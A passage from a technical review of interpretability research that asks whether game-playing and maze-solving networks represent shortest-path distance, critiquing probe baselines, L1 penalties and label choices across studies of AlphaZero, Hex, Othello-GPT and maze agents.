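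The refits also produced very different weights each time. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the similarity of two directions can be measured by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. For nearness to the goal, the average cosine between fits was 0.06 on the high-level state, barely above the 0.035 expected of random directions, and 0.34 on the low-level state. For squares on the shortest route, it was 0.77 on the high-level state and 0.84 on the low-level state. The fitting procedure therefore does not reliably find a single direction for nearness in the high-level state.

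The last three rows of the table describe the route the network has drawn so far, not the maze. Their scores rise sharply between steps 0 and 15, but so does the share of mazes with a valid route. In a sample of 300 mazes, 24.7 percent of the drawn routes were valid at step 0, 88.7 percent after the next update and about 93 percent by the end. Always giving the more common answer would therefore be about 75 percent accurate at step 0 ("no") and about 93 percent accurate at step 15 ("yes").

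The probes for a valid route improved much less relative to those guesses than the table suggests. On the low-level state, they were less accurate than the better guess at step 0 and no more accurate at step 15. On the high-level state, they beat it by about 9 points at first and 3 at the end. Rodrigues and Kang say these features become more accessible as the network repeats its computation, but much of the rise in accuracy could come from the answer becoming "yes" in most mazes.

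Nonlinear probes with two hidden layers did about as well as linear ones on the high-level state. On the low-level state they scored up to 17.4 points higher, mainly when predicting whether the drawn route connects the start and the goal. This gain is inconsistent with the table, which lists a linear probe at 92.3 percent accuracy, at most 7.7 points below a perfect score. The comparison may have used different fits or a different score. If the gain is real, the low-level state holds some information about the route that a linear probe cannot recover.

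Rodrigues and Kang also tried to predict each square's distance to the start and to the goal, divided by the largest distance in the maze. They give no scores for these targets, or for the drawn route's length divided by the shortest route's length. They say they omitted the scores because the targets hardly varied in the test data, which made R² unreliable.

For example, suppose 99 of 100 routes have a length ratio of exactly 1 and one has a ratio of 1.1. A probe that is wrong by only 0.01 on every route has an R² of about −0.01, because R² compares the probe's squared errors with the variance of the ratios, which is almost zero. Reporting the probe's average error alongside the error from always guessing 1 would be more useful.

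The same explanation is unlikely to hold for the distances, because in every maze the distance to the goal runs from 0 at the goal to 1 at the farthest square and so should vary a great deal between squares. The labels may have been prepared incorrectly. Whatever the cause, the missing scores are not evidence that the network does not represent distance. Repeating the probe with distances in steps would be worthwhile, since dividing by the largest distance can give the same label to a square 20 steps away in one maze and a square 60 steps away in another.

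### Distances between embeddings

A network might also represent distance by giving nearby places similar activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to an input, and embedding distance is the straight-line distance between two such lists. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* compares embedding distances with distances between coordinates, which ignore the walls, while *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* compares them with shortest-path lengths.

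The network in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* learned from a random walk of 4 million steps through one maze. Given two places, it had to tell whether the walk had visited them exactly τ steps apart (τ is called the horizon) or whether they had been paired at random. The training used no distances, routes or rewards.

The network gives each place *x* an embedding *h*(*x*) of length 1 and scores a pair by a weighted version of $h(x)\cdot h(y)$. Since both embeddings have length 1,

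$$\|h(x)-h(y)\|^2 = 2 - 2\,h(x)\cdot h(y),$$

so a higher score means a smaller distance between the embeddings. An ideal score would be the logarithm of how much more often the walk is at *y* exactly τ steps after *x* than at a random moment.

This score is related to shortest paths because a random walk spreads through a maze like heat and has to go around the walls. After a short time τ, the chance of finding the walk at distance *d* is roughly proportional to $e^{-d^2/4\alpha\tau}$, where α measures how fast the walk spreads. The logarithm of that chance falls in proportion to *d*². If the squared embedding distance follows the score, the embedding distance is proportional to *d*.

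After a long time, the walk's position no longer depends on exactly where it started. In two rooms joined by a narrow door, the position stops depending on the starting corner long before it stops depending on the starting room. The score then mainly reflects which parts of the maze are well connected.

The proof for short times is about continuous motion, not whole steps on a grid, so it only suggests what the trained network should do. The rank correlations between embedding distances and true distances agree with it fairly well:

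| Horizon in steps | 1 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs at most 8 steps apart | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Pairs farther apart | −0.01 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

At a horizon of 1, training never presents two distant places as a genuine pair, whether they are 20 or 60 steps apart. It therefore does little to make embeddings differ more at 60 steps than at 20, which would explain the correlation of −0.01. A horizon of 16 works well for both near and far pairs.

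Because this comparison has no weights to fit, it avoids the objection that *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* raises to probes in a fixed maze. But it can miss a distance that a linear probe would easily find. If a network stored the exact distance to the goal in one of 512 activations, the correlation could be near 0. Rank correlation also ignores scale, so it can't measure error in steps.

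The maze is still fixed and the network's only input is a position, so anything the embeddings reflect about the walls must come from the weights. This is different from computing a distance in a maze the network has never seen. The comparison also lacks a straight-line baseline, which could do well on near pairs because short routes are often nearly straight. The 0.97 for far pairs is harder to explain by straight-line distance.

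The embeddings guide movement because the planner was built to use them. A second network predicts where each possible move would lead, and the planner chooses the move that most improves the score for the goal. The planner reached the goal in 92 or 97 percent of trials between distant places in this maze, depending on how it combined the horizons. Few game-playing agents have such a planner. In the agent examined in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), for example, the channels that help steer it towards a piece of cheese track the cheese's location, not its distance.

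### Training a network to output distance

A network can also learn distance directly from labels. In *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022) trained a Sokoban network to output the logarithm of the number of moves left, along with a probability for each of the four possible moves. They needed an explicit number because they used the network to guide a search program.

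They collected 10,871 levels designed by people and ran a conventional solver on each for up to 10 minutes. It solved 8,272 of them, and the positions along its solutions became the training data. If *v* is the number of moves left in the solver's solution and *h* is the network's prediction, the loss for distance is

$$(\log h - \log v)^2.$$

Many solutions had hundreds or thousands of moves, and the logarithm keeps the longest from dominating the training.

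The labels may overestimate the shortest-path distance, because the solver's solutions could be longer than necessary. Every training position lies on a solution, so the training data contains no unsolvable positions. The network still outputs a finite distance for a position where a box is permanently stuck. One of its four input grids makes part of the task easier by marking the squares the player could reach if there were no boxes.

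The predicted distance helped the search, but the move probabilities helped more. With a limit of 32,000 positions per level, a search that explored positions in order of depth solved 11.2 percent of the test levels. Adding the predicted distance raised this to 25.0 percent. A search using the move probabilities alone solved 44.6 percent, and one combining them with depth and predicted distance solved 50.0 percent. A network can therefore be a useful guide to the next move without estimating distance accurately, so it is less surprising that an agent trained only on reward might store directions instead of distances.

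Feng and colleagues did not probe their network, but it would be a good test of the probing method. The network outputs a distance estimate, so its last layers must contain that estimate. If probes could not find it there, their failure to find distance in an ordinary Sokoban agent would be very weak evidence that the agent does not represent distance.

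## How does probe error change across layers and over training?

No study seems to have tracked probe error for shortest-path distance during training, in Quoridor, Hex, mazes or any other game. The closest result is from Hex, where Lovering and colleagues compared a network's first-layer weights with the distances between cells at successive checkpoints. The other curves below are for different quantities, such as material in chess, walls in mazes and future moves. A curve for distance would probably show the same few patterns, each with more than one explanation.

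### Reading a grid of errors

Fitting a probe to every layer at every checkpoint produces a grid of errors. The numbers in this one are invented. They are the average errors, in squares walked, of linear probes for shortest-path distance in a 20-layer network, always on the same test mazes:

| Probe reads | Untrained | 20,000 training steps | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
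| Layer 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Layer 10 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 15 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Layer 20 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The raw input does not depend on the network's weights, so the errors in the first row stay constant as long as the mazes stay the same. The first column shows errors for the untrained network and is the baseline for the columns to its right.

At the last checkpoint, the error falls from 2.4 on the raw input to 0.5 at layer 15. A step-by-step method such as a flood would produce this pattern, because it reaches distant squares only in later layers. A researcher can test that explanation by reporting the error separately for each distance. If it is right, short distances should become readable in earlier layers than long ones. If the error falls equally for all distances, the later layers may instead hold a correlated quantity, such as the value,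 or they may hold the same information in fewer activations, which an L1 probe reads more easily.

The error then rises again, to 1.6 at layer 20. The last layers feed the move and value outputs, which may not require the distance, so the network may have used the distance and then overwritten it. The distance could also still be there, but in a nonlinear form or spread over too many activations for an L1 probe. In AlphaZero, each layer after the first adds new numbers to a copy of the previous layer's activations and then sets negative results to 0, so information tends to persist unless later layers cancel it or obscure it with other activity. Fitting L2 and nonlinear probes to both the last layer and the raw board would help show whether the distance is gone or only harder to read.

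At layer 10, the probe error halves between 20,000 and 40,000 training steps. The network may have learned to compute distance in that period. There are no checkpoints in between, so the change could have taken 1,000 steps or all 20,000.

An L1 penalty can also make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose one activation is always exactly proportional to the distance, and its standard deviation *s* grows slowly during training. If the distances have a standard deviation of 1, the best L1 probe on this activation ignores it until *s* exceeds λ/2, and after that

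$$R^2 = 1-\left(\frac{\lambda}{2s}\right)^2.$$

With λ = 0.01, R² is 0 until *s* reaches 0.005, then rises to 0.75 at *s* = 0.01 and 0.94 at *s* = 0.02. Rescaling the activations before fitting removes this effect.

The error can also stay flat across a row or column. If it stays near the error of a probe on the raw input, the network may not represent the distance in a form the probe can read. If it is low from the start, the distance may be easy to read from the input, or may hardly vary in the test data.

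Average probe error can stay the same across layers while the errors on individual mazes change. Suppose a probe's error at layer 10 is 0 on half the mazes and 2 on the other half, and the reverse is true at layer 15. The average error is 1 at both layers, although the error on every maze has changed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses a measure that can detect such changes in a chess network. For each layer, it records the share of puzzles solved at that layer and the share solved at that layer or any earlier one. If the second share is larger, some puzzles solved at an earlier layer are no longer solved at this one. The same comparison would work for a distance probe if a maze counted as solved when the prediction was within one step of the true distance.

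In recurrent networks, probe performance can also vary with the number of updates the network has run. In the Sokoban agent of Taufeeque and colleagues, the F1 of the plan probes rose with more updates.

### When the player changes the data

Using the same positions for every checkpoint keeps the test data constant as the agent improves, but this does not work for labels that depend on what the agent will do. The correct labels then differ between a half-trained agent and a fully trained one. Bush and colleagues used labels of this kind, such as the direction of the next push, so they ran each checkpoint's agent for 1,000 episodes to fit the probes and 500 to test them. The datasets vary in size because the agent's behaviour changes during training.

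This keeps the labels correct but makes scores harder to compare, because an early agent may push boxes less often or less predictably, which changes how well a simple guess does. Refitting a probe to the raw board for each checkpoint would measure this effect, since any change in that probe's score must come from the data. Using the same number of positions each time would remove differences due to the amount of data.

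Shortest-path distance depends only on the board, so researchers can use the same mazes and starting positions at every checkpoint. They can also measure the effect of the data by testing each network on positions from both agents' games. These errors, again invented, show how misleading a comparison without this step could be:

| | Positions from the early agent's games | Positions from the late agent's games |
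|---|---|---|
| Probe on the early network | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Probe on the late network | 1.8 | 0.9 |

When the networks are tested on the same positions, the error falls by only 10 percent. If each network were tested only on its own games, the error would seem to fall by 55 percent, from 2.0 to 0.9, because the late agent's positions are easier. This may be because the late agent rarely moves far from the goal.

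Positions from human games may be unfamiliar to an early AlphaZero checkpoint, which has played mostly poor games, so a low probe score on these fixed positions could partly reflect that unfamiliarity. Lovering and colleagues make a similar point about their artificial Hex boards, which might never occur in self-play. Recurrent agents are even harder to test on fixed positions because their activations depend on earlier moves. Replaying a late agent's game through an early network gives it a history of moves that it would not have chosen.

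### Chess: when concepts become readable

The most detailed grids come from McGrath and colleagues. They probed AlphaZero's chess network for 93 quantities from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and another 116 that they programmed themselves. These quantities, which they call concepts, include numbers, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move, and yes-or-no facts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

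Each linear probe had 100,000 positions for fitting and another 30,000 for testing. The logistic probes had between 50,363 and 100,000 for fitting, because balancing true and false cases left less data for rare concepts.

The results were compared with two controls, probes on the raw input and probes trained to predict random numbers. The second control gives each position its own random number, so it has the weakness described earlier and cannot show how much a probe memorises. The earliest checkpoints are a better control because their weights are still nearly random.

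Different concepts produced very different curves:

| Concept | Across the layers of the trained network | Over training |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | R² above 0.75 after 10 layers | Very low at first, rises after 16,000 steps, levels off near 128,000 |
| One side's material, from piece counts | Easy to read everywhere, including the raw input | Easy to read throughout |
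| Difference in material, from piece counts | Rises with depth | Readable only after training |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Rises throughout the network | Learned during training |
| Stockfish's threats and imbalance scores | Peak in an early layer, then fall sharply | The late fall appears in well-trained networks |

The mate threat is the concept closest to a distance. It is true when the opponent could checkmate in one move if it were their turn, so it is a threshold on the number of moves to mate. McGrath and colleagues take the rise in its probe accuracy through the network as a sign that later layers work out the consequences of the opponent's possible moves. They conclude that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead without search. This does not show that the network distinguishes a mate in three from a mate in five.

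Another Stockfish score gives a bonus for a passed pawn (one that no opposing pawn can stop), which grows as the pawn nears the far edge of the board. The paper's discussion of results does not single out this concept, but many of the concepts with low scores involve pawns. The authors suggest that the L1 penalty may be the cause, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and information about them may need more weights.

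The penalty can prevent a probe from reading even an exact weighted sum of the input, as it did with the difference in material. This difference counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts one side's total from the other's. To compute it from the input, the probe would need about 600 nonzero weights, one for each type of piece on each square where it can stand, and the penalty keeps it from using that many. McGrath and colleagues think the probe improves over training because the later layers store the difference more compactly. The improvement cannot mean that the network made a nonlinear quantity linear, because the difference is already linear in the input. A probe for a distance, such as Manhattan distance, could also improve because the network stored it in fewer activations as it trained.

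Changing the definition of a concept can also reverse the trend. The simple difference in material became easier to decode in deeper layers. Stockfish's middlegame material score, which also depends on where the pieces stand, was easiest to decode in an early layer and became harder to decode after that. Probes for Manhattan distance and shortest-path distance might likewise show opposite trends in the same network.

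Probe accuracy for many concepts began to improve at around 32,000 training steps, and AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network settled on standard openings. The total probability it gave to the four most common replies to White's king-pawn opening rose from 20 to 80 percent. The 64,000-step version won 82.3 percent of its games against the 32,000-step version from tactical openings and 76.6 percent from quieter ones.

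Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author, also compared successive checkpoints by looking at 100 games from each pairing before he saw the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version understood the value of pieces only crudely, while the 32,000-step version understood it well. This fits a separate analysis that used chess concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output. Material became a useful predictor at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became useful at about 32,000.

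The probe results and the play change at nearly the same time, but so many concepts improve together that it is hard to attribute the change to any one of them. If the probe error for distance had also dropped at 32,000 steps, the drop could have been a by-product of general improvement. A drop in the error for detours without a matching drop for Manhattan distance would be better evidence that the network had learned to account for walls.

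McGrath and colleagues also expect the timing of the improvement to depend on how often the program updates the network that plays the training games, which it did every 1,000 steps. They rule out the simple explanation that the network improved once it had used up the random games it started with, because those were gone within 250 steps.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, may also have influenced these patterns. It fell to a tenth of its starting value at 100,000 steps, shortly before the score for Stockfish's evaluation levelled off. The late-layer fall for imbalance also appeared after about 100,000 steps. The paper does not test whether the lower learning rate caused either change. A second training run gave similar grids, so the patterns are unlikely to be due to one particular set of starting weights, but that run cannot separate the effect of the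 game from that of the learning-rate schedule.

Some of the largest errors had a common cause. "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" examines the positions where the probe at layer 10 of the final network was most wrong about Stockfish's total score. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search continues through such exchanges, so its evaluation does not have to account for them, whereas AlphaZero's network may need to. A similar check would be useful for distance. If the worst errors in Quoridor all occurred in positions where a jump shortens the path, the network might represent distance in squares instead of moves.

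According to the paper, there is no value of R² above which a concept is definitely present. The paper suggests that a sharp rise in R² is stronger evidence than a high score alone, but describes this as an intuition. The probes also cannot distinguish a concept from another quantity that varies with it, and all the probe results are correlations.

### Hex: patterns, search and distances between cells

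Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style agent for 9×9 Hex whose main network has eight layers of 512 units. Every unit in the first layer receives the whole board, so the architecture does not encode which cells are adjacent.

They probed for nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which either of two empty cells between two stones would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other. For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its stones scattered at random.

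As a control, they moved every cell of the board to a new random location, using the same rearrangement for every board, and fitted another probe to the resulting activations. Selectivity is the accuracy on normal boards minus the accuracy on rearranged ones. A probe on the raw input would do equally well on both, because its weights can be rearranged to match. Any substantial selectivity must therefore come from the network's layers. But rearranged boards look nothing like the games the network was trained on, so its activations may be less informative about them in general, which would also raise selectivity.

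The best layer for probing a pattern depended on how close the pattern was to deciding the game. In the "short-term" version of each board, the pattern was already connected to both of the player's edges, so completing it would win, and probes were most accurate in the last layers. In the "long-term" version, the pattern was not connected to the edges, and by the end of training probes were most accurate in the middle layers. The paper suggests this difference may arise because short-term patterns require information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine, or because they are more useful for choosing the next move.

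A short-term probe could also succeed just by detecting that the player is about to win, because scattering the stones of a connected pattern breaks the player's chain. The last layers need that information for the value output. The authors acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their tests of play, each of which could be seen as a test of stopping an opponent who is about to win.

They report the same tendency in smaller networks, although one of these had only two layers and so no middle layer. They also find it in the chess results, where check is easier to read in later layers than material imbalance. Their comparison leaves out Stockfish's threats score, which also concerns the next few moves but peaks in the early layers. So the rule that short-term information is found in the last layers does not hold for every concept.

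To find out when the agent could use each pattern, the researchers built 100 boards per pattern on which only the right replies win. With search, the agent began to pass these tests about halfway through training. The network's move choices without search improved later, as did probe accuracy. The researchers conclude that the agent first finds the patterns through search and the network then learns them by imitating the search. This order is plausible, but they date each improvement to when the measure first rose 5 percent above its starting value, and a 5 percent rise in tests passed need not represent the same amount of learning as a 5 percent rise in probe accuracy.

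Their analysis of the board's geometry comes closest to tracking distance over training. The first layer multiplies a list of ones and zeros marking the stones by a table of weights, so each cell has its own list of 512 weights for a stone of the player to move. The authors compared these lists for every pair of cells using the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For each cell, they then ranked all the others by this score and checked the ranking against the true distances.

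Their measure of agreement is called normalised discounted cumulative gain. It adds up a relevance score for each cell, which should be higher for closer cells, after dividing it by a number that grows with the cell's rank *r*:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_r \frac{\text{relevance}_r}{\log_2(r+1)}.$$

The result is then divided by the best possible total. The first cell in the ranking has a weight of 1, the seventh 1/3 and the sixty-third 1/6.

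The agreement began to improve about halfway through training. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the highest scores were nearly always the true neighbours. The network learned the board and the patterns at about the same time.

This result shows that the weights reflect which cells are adjacent, but it is weaker evidence about longer distances, because a cell in the middle of a Hex board has six neighbours and the measure counts the top six ranks most heavily. The weights are also the same in every position, so the comparison covers distance on an empty board, like Manhattan distance on a square grid, and leaves out the effect of stones that block the way.

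Late in training, the match became slightly worse along the edges, where some cells had their highest scores with cells two places away. A player's edge connects all of that player's stones on it, so two cells there are closer in the game than on the grid. That might explain part of the change, but not why these cells are exactly two places apart.

A probe for the number of stones still needed to win might do badly on this agent, even if the agent plays well, because its reward is the same for a quick win and a slow one. In one position where it was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games. Training does little to encourage such an agent to estimate the exact distance once the result is safe. An agent that is penalized for every step, like the one in Sokoban, would be a better subject.

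### Mazes: a map that improves with performance

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* tracks probes for walls over the training of two networks. Each network receives a list of the connections between squares, in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and then outputs a route one square at a time. The probes decode the walls when the route begins, after the network has received the whole maze.

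The larger network was trained on mazes with forks, and its probe accuracy improved fastest in the same periods of training as its ability to solve mazes. By the end, it produced exactly the right route in 82.4 percent of new 6×6 mazes without loops. The smaller network was trained only on mazes without forks and never developed a clear linear map. Solving these mazes mostly requires following a corridor, so a map may not have been necessary.

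The paper calls the match in timing "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the network uses the map. Most abilities improve during training, so two can improve together without one causing the other. In a wider set of trained networks, some solved mazes well without a linear map, although the best had one.

In the larger network (12 layers), probe accuracy was highest at layer 2 and then declined. The early layers may gather the scattered connections into a map, which later layers use to choose the route. If so, a probe for shortest-path distance might have its lowest error in a later layer than a probe for walls would, and a study that probed only the best layer for walls could miss the representation of distance.

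Accuracy in this task needs a baseline too. A 6×6 maze has 144 combinations of square and direction, and 24 of them face the outer wall. If the maze has no loops, 70 of the remaining 120 are open. Always answering "wall" at the edge and "open" everywhere else would therefore be right 65 percent of the time, without any knowledge of the maze.

### Leela: a future move in later layers

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues probed the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, for a move it had not yet made. They used the network without search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each square.

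The probe receives the square where Leela's best move lands and predicts where its next move will land, after the opponent's reply. It compares the activations on the two squares. If *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list for the square where the first move lands and *h*<sub>*y*</sub> the list for a candidate square, the score is

$$h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V h_t + c,$$

where fitting finds the tables of weights *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. Unlike a linear probe, this one multiplies activations by each other. A probe of this general kind could overcome the problem described earlier, where a layer holds every square's distance to the goal but a weighted sum cannot pick out the agent's square.

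Probe accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92 percent after layer 12. Probes on an untrained copy of the network reached 15 percent. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2 percent, so the untrained copy still holds some useful information about the board, but most of the accuracy comes from training. The study covers one trained network and no intermediate checkpoints, so we don't know when during training the future move became readable.

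The 92 percent figure applies to 22,500 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected from 900,000 because Leela solves them but a weaker version does not. This selection suits their purpose, because a network that misses the solution would not be expected to represent its later moves. In a curve over training, however, it would exaggerate the improvement, because earlier checkpoints would fail many of the puzzles that the final network solves. A study of distance would have the same problem if it used only mazes that the final network can solve.

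### Flat scores while play improves

A network can also become much better at a game with little change in what probes can decode from it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct moves. The trained models chose the best move in 27 to 76 percent of positions, compared with 0.4 to 8.0 percent for the original models when forced to use the same answer format. Probe scores for properties of the board stayed roughly flat, and Nagar and Tan conclude that the training neither added nor removed this information.

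What did change was how prominent each property was in the activations. For one model, the authors reduced the activations at layer 12 to a two-dimensional map and measured how well its main axis separated groups of boards. Their measure, the F-statistic, is larger when the groups are far apart relative to the spread within each group:

| Boards grouped by | Before reinforcement learning | Midway | End |
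|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 366 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 1,686 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 181 | 194 |
| Symmetry class | 26 | 9 | 12 |

The strategic situation is the closest of these to a distance, because it includes whether a player must block an opponent who is one move from winning. It remained much less prominent than the stage of the game, which the model can compute by counting the moves on the board. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved mainly by making better use of information explicit in the prompt.

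The F-statistic for whose turn it is fell sharply, but the model did not necessarily lose this information. At layer 24 of the trained model, the statistic was 5,484, higher than at layer 12 before training. The exact values also call for some caution because t-SNE, the method used to make the map, keeps similar boards close together but can distort the distances between groups. Part of the change between checkpoints could come from this distortion.

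Flat probe scores are less surprising here than they would be in AlphaZero, which starts from random weights. The language models had already learned from large amounts of text, and the prompt describes the board in words, so much of the information may have been easy for a probe to read before the first game. If a network trained from random weights improved at the game while its probe error for distance stayed flat and no lower than that of a probe on the raw board, it would more likely have learned to play without computing distance, or stored distance in a form the probe could not read.

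## Does a decodable distance show that the network tracks the game and acts on it?

A decodable distance is evidence of state tracking only if the network's input leaves out part of the current state. Researchers have probed such networks for discs, walls and objects rather than distances, but a distance probe would face the same problems.

Whether the network acts on the distance is a separate question, and answering it takes an intervention.

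### A board that the network never sees

*Emergent World Representations* examines Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc flips all the opposing discs that lie in a straight line between it and another disc of its own colour. The input gives only the square of each move. A disc can change colour many times, so its colour at move 40 may depend on much of the earlier game.

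The network has eight layers, each with 512 activations per move. It learned to predict legal moves, not good ones, from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 percent on games it could not have seen.

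The probes read the activations after a move and predict whether each square is black, white or empty. Their error rates in percent varied by layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9 | 20.4–23.1 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4–26.4 | 1.7–11.3 |

The nonlinear result is good evidence that the network tracks the state of the board. The same probe gets about a quarter of the squares wrong when it reads the untrained copy, so it can't be reconstructing the board from the moves by itself. The linear probes were only a few percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one, and their error never fell below 20 percent. The paper concludes that the network stores the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

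### Colours and owners

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* found a simpler explanation. Some of the network's units were active on every other move. One unit in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, this would make sense if it recorded whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black.

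Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" that reached 99.6 percent accuracy. For black, white and empty, linear probes reached 75.0 percent and nonlinear probes 98.7 percent. As a baseline, a linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37 percent. This baseline looks unreliable, because always guessing the most common state of each square at each turn scored 61.8 percent. The main result compares the two kinds of label on the trained network, so it doesn't depend on that baseline.

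A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If *c* is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

$$c = m\,p.$$

When the four combinations of *m* and *p* are equally common, *c* has no correlation with either of them. A linear probe given both numbers can therefore do no better than guess the colour, even though together they determine it exactly. It can still find the empty squares. In the Othello data, 47 percent of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that finds every empty square and guesses the colours at random is wrong on 23.5 percent of squares, which is close to the error of the linear probes in *Emergent World Representations*.

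A nonlinear probe can multiply *m* and *p* itself, and Nanda suspects that the original one did. The two kinds of probe performed differently because of what they were trained to predict, not because the network represents the board nonlinearly.

A distance probe could fail in the same way. Suppose a network plays both sides in Quoridor and stores two path lengths, one for the player to move and one for the opponent. White's path length equals the first number on White's turns and the second on Black's. If the two lengths vary independently and by the same amount, the best linear probe for White's path length averages them and has an R² of 0.5. A linear probe for White's lead over Black would have an R² of 0 if the player to move is ahead as often and by as much as the opponent. Probes for the path length and lead of the player to move would both have an R² of 1.

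Fitting separate probes to White's turns and Black's turns would also solve the problem, without having to guess the right labels. When Nanda fitted a linear probe to only the odd or only the even moves in Othello, the probe was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other moves after he reversed its output.

A failed distance probe is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent distance until the researcher has tried several definitions of it. But each new definition gives the probe another chance to succeed by luck. The comparison between the trained and untrained networks stays fair if the researcher chooses the definition using validation games and repeats the same selection for probes on the untrained network.

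### Rebuilding the board at every move

Othello-GPT need not update its record of the board move by move. The network can use activations from earlier moves, but only from lower layers. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board once per move would take about as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60. The network has eight, so it must compute the current board from the list of moves in fewer steps.

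Nanda and colleagues found something that resembles an update. They could identify which discs the latest move had flipped using a linear probe, with an F1 of up to 97.1 percent. The flipped discs are the difference between the previous board and the current one, but Nanda and colleagues don't explain how the network combines them with the rest of the board.

The record's accuracy also varies with how long a square has been in its current state. In *Emergent World Representations*, nonlinear probes of moderate size were less accurate for squares that had just changed and for those that had not changed for a long time. The paper interprets this as a period of uncertainty after each change, followed later by forgetting.

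Both errors would matter for distance. In Quoridor, omitting a single old wall from the network's representation could produce a large error in the decoded distance. Averaging the probe's error over all positions would hide this if most old walls had little effect on the shortest path. Researchers could score the probe separately on positions where the shortest path depends on a recent wall and those where it depends on an old one.

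### Walls and objects out of view

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* tests a different kind of tracking, in which only the agent moves but most of the maze is out of view at any moment. In its Memory Maze, an agent sees a randomly generated maze in first person and has to visit coloured objects in a changing order. The study trained several networks to predict recorded views, then probed their internal states for the wall layout and the objects' positions relative to the agent.

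One control is especially useful for state tracking. The study fitted the same probes to a network that encodes only the current image, so anything it gets right could come from the present view or from general regularities of the mazes:

| Probe reads | Walls, 9×9 (% correct) | Walls, 15×15 (% correct) | Objects, 9×9 (squared error) | Objects, 15×15 (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant guess) | 80.8 | 78.3 | 23.9 | 64.8 |
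| Current view | 84.1 | 78.7 | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Best network with memory | 94.0 | 80.5 | 6.2 | 33.8 |

The difference between the last two rows is the evidence of memory. It is substantial for both walls and objects in the small maze. In the large maze, memory reduces the squared error for objects by 40 percent but adds less than two percentage points for walls.

In the large maze, a distance probe might therefore do fairly well by using the object's stored position, even though the network stores information about hardly any of the walls in between. Scoring the probe only on the extra distance the walls add would reveal this.

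These are the four-layer probes described earlier, which the study used because linear probes did poorly at combining the network's state with the agent's position. The probe needs that position because the wall labels use fixed map coordinates, which the agent can't determine from its own view. If the network's state indicates a wall two squares ahead, locating that wall on the map requires knowing where the agent stands and which way it faces.

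The deeper probes do not seem to create the map themselves. Probes with more than four layers did little better than four-layer ones, and a four-layer probe on an untrained network was only marginally better than the constant guess. A linear probe might do much better if the labels described walls relative to the agent, just as different labels helped with Othello.

Shortest-path distance is the same whether the map is fixed or turns with the agent, so a distance probe would not need the agent's coordinates. If the network stored the distance to each object, a linear probe could in principle read those distances even though it can't read the map.

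The study also has indirect evidence that remembering locations helps the agent. It trained an agent called Dreamer with and without an extra objective of predicting the objects' positions from its internal state. Unlike a probe, this objective changed the network's weights. The average number of objects that the agent reached per episode rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in 11×11 mazes and from 21.4 to 37.3 in 13×13 mazes. It hardly changed in 9×9 mazes, where the agent was already close to the maximum. However, the experiment can't link any particular activation to a particular move.

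### Shifting a decoded distance

An intervention makes that link more directly. If a linear probe reads the distance as $\hat d = w\cdot h + b$, a researcher can change the decoded distance by any amount δ by replacing the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + \frac{\delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

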